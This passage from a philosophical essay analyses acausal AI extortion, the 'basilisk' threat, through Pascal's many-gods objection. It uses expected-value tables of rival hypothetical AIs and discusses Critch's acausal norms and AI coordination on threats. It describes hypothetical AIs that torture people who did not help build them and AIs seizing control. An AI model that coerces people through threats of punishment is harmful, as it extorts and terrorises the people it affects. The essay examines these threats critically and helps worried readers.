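The closest equivalent to Diderot's imam is a second AI that wants the target's help for itself. Suppose there are two possible AIs, and each has a 1 in 10 million chance of punishing her for a billion years if she doesn't help it. As in the earlier example, the punishment is as bad as losing 1 trillion good days, and helping an AI means giving up 1,000. If she helps neither AI, her expected loss is 200,000 days. If she helps one, it is 101,000, made up of the 1,000 days she gives up and an expected loss of 100,000 from the other AI. She is therefore better off helping one than refusing both, even though she doesn't know which to help.

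Other possible AIs can cancel the threat only if some of them would treat her better for refusing than for complying. One might punish people who had helped a punishing AI. Another might punish people who had hastened any AI at all, including the staff of ordinary software companies. A third might reward people who had refused. The next table adds them to the wager, where *c* is what she gives up by complying and *H* is the harm of the punishment. It assumes that at most one of these AIs will exist, and that the reward is as good as the punishment is bad.

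| | An AI punishes those who refused | An AI punishes those who helped a punishing AI | An AI punishes those who hastened any AI | An AI rewards those who refused | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented probability | 100 in a billion | 40 in a billion | 30 in a billion | 20 in a billion | The rest |
| Comply | −*c* | −*c* − *H* | −*c* − *H* | −*c* | −*c* |
| Refuse | −*H* | 0 | 0 | +*H* | 0 |

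The AIs in the second and third columns raise *q*_C, the chance of punishment if she complies, from zero to 70 in a billion. Her expected loss from complying is therefore 1,000 + 70,000 = 71,000 days. If she refuses, her expected loss is 100,000 days from the punishing AI, minus an expected gain of 20,000 from the AI that rewards her, or 80,000 in total. Complying is still better, but by only 9,000 days, compared with 99,000 without the rival AIs.

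All three rivals count equally against complying, so only their combined probability matters.

| Combined probability of the three rivals | Result of complying, compared with refusing |
|---|---|
| 0 | Better by 99,000 days |
| 90 in a billion | Better by 9,000 days |
| 99 in a billion | Equally good |
| 100 in a billion | Worse by 1,000 days |
| 200 in a billion | Worse by 101,000 days |

The arguments that Pascal's defenders use to rank gods give little support to the punishing AI. If we dismiss hypotheses that have no tradition behind them, we have to dismiss an AI that someone described on a forum in 2010. Simplicity doesn't favour it either, because "punish those who refused" is no simpler than "punish those who helped". Bartha's process relies on the tendency of people who live as believers to come to believe. A target can send money to a project without believing in it more, and she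 has no reason to think that an AI is more likely to exist because it would be a good bet.

### When a small difference matters

In the example, the rivals cancel the threat even if they are only 99% as likely as the punishing AI, because the target also saves 1,000 days by refusing.

That margin shrinks as the punishment grows. Duncan's calculation for gods shows the same thing. If *H* is the value of salvation, choosing Christianity is better than choosing neither religion only if:

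(chance of a god who saves Christians − chance of a god who saves sceptics) > *f*/*H*

Here *f* stands for all the finite gains and losses that favour unbelief. The test for complying has the same form, with *c*/*H* on the right-hand side. When *H* is enormous, *c*/*H* is almost zero, so the result depends almost entirely on which of the two probabilities is larger.

Suppose the rivals have a combined probability of 99.9 in a billion, against 100 in a billion for the punishing AI. With a punishment of 1 trillion days, the difference is worth 100 days to the target, less than the 1,000 days she would lose by complying, so she should refuse. If every AI's punishment or reward were a thousand times larger, the difference would be worth 100,000 days and she should comply. But if the rivals' probability were 100.1 in a billion, the larger stakes would make complying worse by 101,000 days, so her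 decision would depend on the fourth digit of a probability she had made up.

If she thinks the difference is as likely to favour refusing as complying, and by the same amount, the two possibilities cancel out. She would still lose 1,000 days by complying, so she should refuse, however long the punishment. This goes beyond Duncan's conclusion, because someone who can't tell which of two probabilities is larger might also decline to say that each is equally likely to be larger. Her calculation would then give no answer, but it would give her no reason to comply either.

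Adding more AIs to the table may make a frightened reader feel worse, because it gives her more of them to fear. *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a LessWrong post for people in this position, describes users who are told why they needn't worry and then ask about a case the explanation didn't cover. For every new AI the reader imagines punishing her for refusing, she can just as easily imagine one that would punish her for complying, so imagining more of them doesn't make either choice safer.

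### Which AIs people are likely to build

People build AIs for particular purposes, such as writing software or answering customers' questions, and most of the minds we could describe would be useless for any such purpose. So the mere possibility of an AI with the opposite demand isn't enough to cancel the threat. A defender of the threat can say that we should compare the AIs that people might actually build.

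Franklin, in *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory*, makes a similar complaint about the debate over gods. He says philosophers let themselves invent gods with strange motives, but people who analyse real risks, such as safety engineers at nuclear power plants, can't do the same. An engineer deciding whether to strengthen a cooling pipe wouldn't cancel the risk of a leak against the risk that a spirit will punish her for strengthening it.

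This is a good reply to anyone who thinks inventing rivals is enough to dismiss the threat, but it also applies to the punishing AI. Tormenting people who failed to fund it, or people who did, would not obviously help an AI built to design medicines. If knowing how people build AIs makes all four AIs in the table a thousand times less likely, the probability of the punishing AI falls to 0.1 in a billion and that of its rivals to 0.09 in a billion. The difference is then worth 10 days, far less than the 1,000 days she would lose by complying. Even if she ignored the rivals, she would expect to lose only 100 days by refusing.

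The way people build AIs might still favour the punishing AI over its rivals. An AI with almost any goal could have started on it earlier if people had built the AI sooner, so many AIs might have reason to wish they had received more help. An AI would need a more unusual goal to wish that people had helped less. Someone could conclude that it is safest to support AI research in general, since that would suit most possible AIs. This resembles Jordan's advice to choose some religion or other.

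However, AIs with different goals may be competitors. If faster research lets one of them arrive first and take control, the others lose, so supporting AI research in general doesn't benefit them all. An AI that wishes people had helped it also has no reason to punish them unless its policy of punishment would have brought in more help. If such policies work, an AI whose builders dread torture could also use one to discourage people from helping to create a torturer. If they don't work, neither AI has a strategic reason to punish anyone.

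The two threats would not be equally severe, though. An AI with humane goals wouldn't torture anyone for a billion years. Even if it were certain to punish those who had helped a torturer, with a penalty as bad as losing 10,000 good days, that would be only a tenth of the 100,000 days the target expected to lose by refusing in the original example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes make a similar point about gods, that rivals who don't offer an infinite reward can't compete with one who does. A humane AI's milder threat therefore can't cancel a cruel one's. A rival could cancel it only if it were about as extreme as the punishing AI, and people are also unlikely to build such a rival on purpose.

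That leaves AIs that turn out badly by accident and AIs that cruel people build. We have little evidence about whether they would be more likely to torment those who refused or those who helped. Helpers would be easier to identify because they leave records of what they did. In the original example, the punishment had a 1 in 10 chance of reaching the target if she refused. If an AI that punishes helpers was almost certain to find her after she complied, it could cancel the threat even if it was only a tenth as likely as the original AI to exist, have the necessary power and follow through.

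### Could rival AIs agree on a demand?

Threats from rival AIs would no longer cancel if the AIs cooperated. Functional decision theory and its relatives are supposed to help agents cooperate without communicating, so AIs that can make acausal threats might also be able to settle their differences acausally. For example, they might all demand that people support AI research, and share the benefits among themselves.

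But other agreements are possible. Suppose one AI threatens people who refuse and another threatens people who comply, and the target judges the threats about equal and refuses. The first AI gets no help from her, and its policy requires it to use resources on punishing her, so it would do better to drop its threat. The second AI then has no threat to oppose and can drop its own. An agreement to make no threats would save both AIs the effort of making them, and neither would have to accept the other's goals.

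A joint demand would also have to be acceptable to AIs that want her to do opposite things. An AI that exists to prevent torture has little reason to join a scheme that uses torture, even in return for a share of the help. Each member would also have as much incentive as a single AI to skip the punishment.

To respond to such an agreement, the target would have to predict which AIs took part, what they agreed to and whether they would keep to it. That is much harder than predicting one AI's policy, and Yudkowsky thought no one on Earth could do even that. If she can't predict the agreement at all, it can't give her a reason to comply, although she may fear that one exists.

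### Norms against threats

Powerful agents might instead agree to forbid threats like this. In *Acausal normalcy*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that we should think less about deals between two distant agents and more about norms that many such agents could accept.

Critch suggests that such agents would write proofs about each other rather than run the simulations of each other that people often imagine. Simulation can go on forever, with the first agent simulating the second, which is simulating the first. With proofs, each agent could follow the rule "I cooperate if I can prove that a proof of our cooperation would be enough to make it happen". A short theorem called Payor's Lemma then shows that they all cooperate. The theorem applies whatever they cooperate on, so it could support a joint threat as easily as a ban on threats.

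Critch's case for a ban depends on which norms many different agents would accept. He thinks respect for boundaries, such as cell membranes, skin and national borders, is a good candidate. The norm is to get consent from whoever is on the other side before crossing. He suggests, for example, that distant civilizations should get our consent before sending copies of themselves or their ideas into our part of the universe. He doesn't explicitly say that the norms forbid threats of torture, but it is hard to see how a threat to torture a copy of someone could respect anyone's boundaries when nobody agreed to receive the threat or to create the copy.

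Critch also warns that his argument doesn't make AI safe. People often break widely accepted norms, and he strongly suspects that AIs would not automatically discover and obey these norms. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, asked in the comments why powerful agents would adopt norms instead of merging all their goals into one. He added that if most civilizations lose control of the AIs they build, most of the agents involved might be such AIs. Critch replied that even a merger needs boundaries, because the agents would have to decide how much weight each goal gets and how to stop any of them from exaggerating its preferences to gain a larger share.

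Even if such norms exist, they might not protect humans. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Acausal normalcy* asks who would count as a partner in the agreement, and suggests that anyone who tried to exploit it would lose its protection. That would discourage AIs from threatening other members, but humans might be left out, just as agreements among people do little for the animals they eat. The LessWrong post for worried readers compares humanity to a child in a room full of adults, some friendly and others not. According to the post, humans probably can't take part in these dealings yet, and the whole subject is unsettled.

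Critch's argument therefore gives the target some reason to think an AI is less likely to follow through, but she shouldn't rely on it to rule the punishment out. It also weakens the argument from coordination. Anyone who says AIs could agree on a joint threat has to explain why they wouldn't agree to ban such threats instead.

### Gods and AIs compared

The many-gods objection is stronger against the AI threat than against Pascal for two reasons. First, Christians can cite scripture and the testimony of other believers, whereas the target has no testimony about a punishing AI. Duncan considers the New Testament extremely weak evidence at best for a god who saves only Christians, but he accepts that nothing similar supports a god who saves only sceptics. Second, the target relies on an argument about what an AI might want, and by a similar argument, other AIs have a reason to make the opposite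 threat.

The target's other advantage is that the AI's punishment is finite. Once we repair Pascal's wager so that probabilities matter, even a slightly higher probability for one god outweighs any sacrifice in this life. In the AI's case, the sacrifice still counts, so threats from rival AIs only have to come close to cancelling this one. The longer the punishment, the closer they have to come. If the target gives some probability to an endless punishment, she loses this advantage and has to compare the probabilities of endless punishments from AIs with opposite demands.

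The objection is also weaker against the AI threat than against Pascal's wager, because people can examine existing AI systems and find out what their builders intend. Pascal held that reason can't settle whether God exists, which makes it hard for him to rule out any rival god. If a capable group were openly building a machine to punish people who refused to help, that would be evidence for that threat and not for its opposite, and the people threatened couldn't cancel it by imagining another machine. Without such evidence, they can't say with any confidence that refusing is more dangerous than complying.
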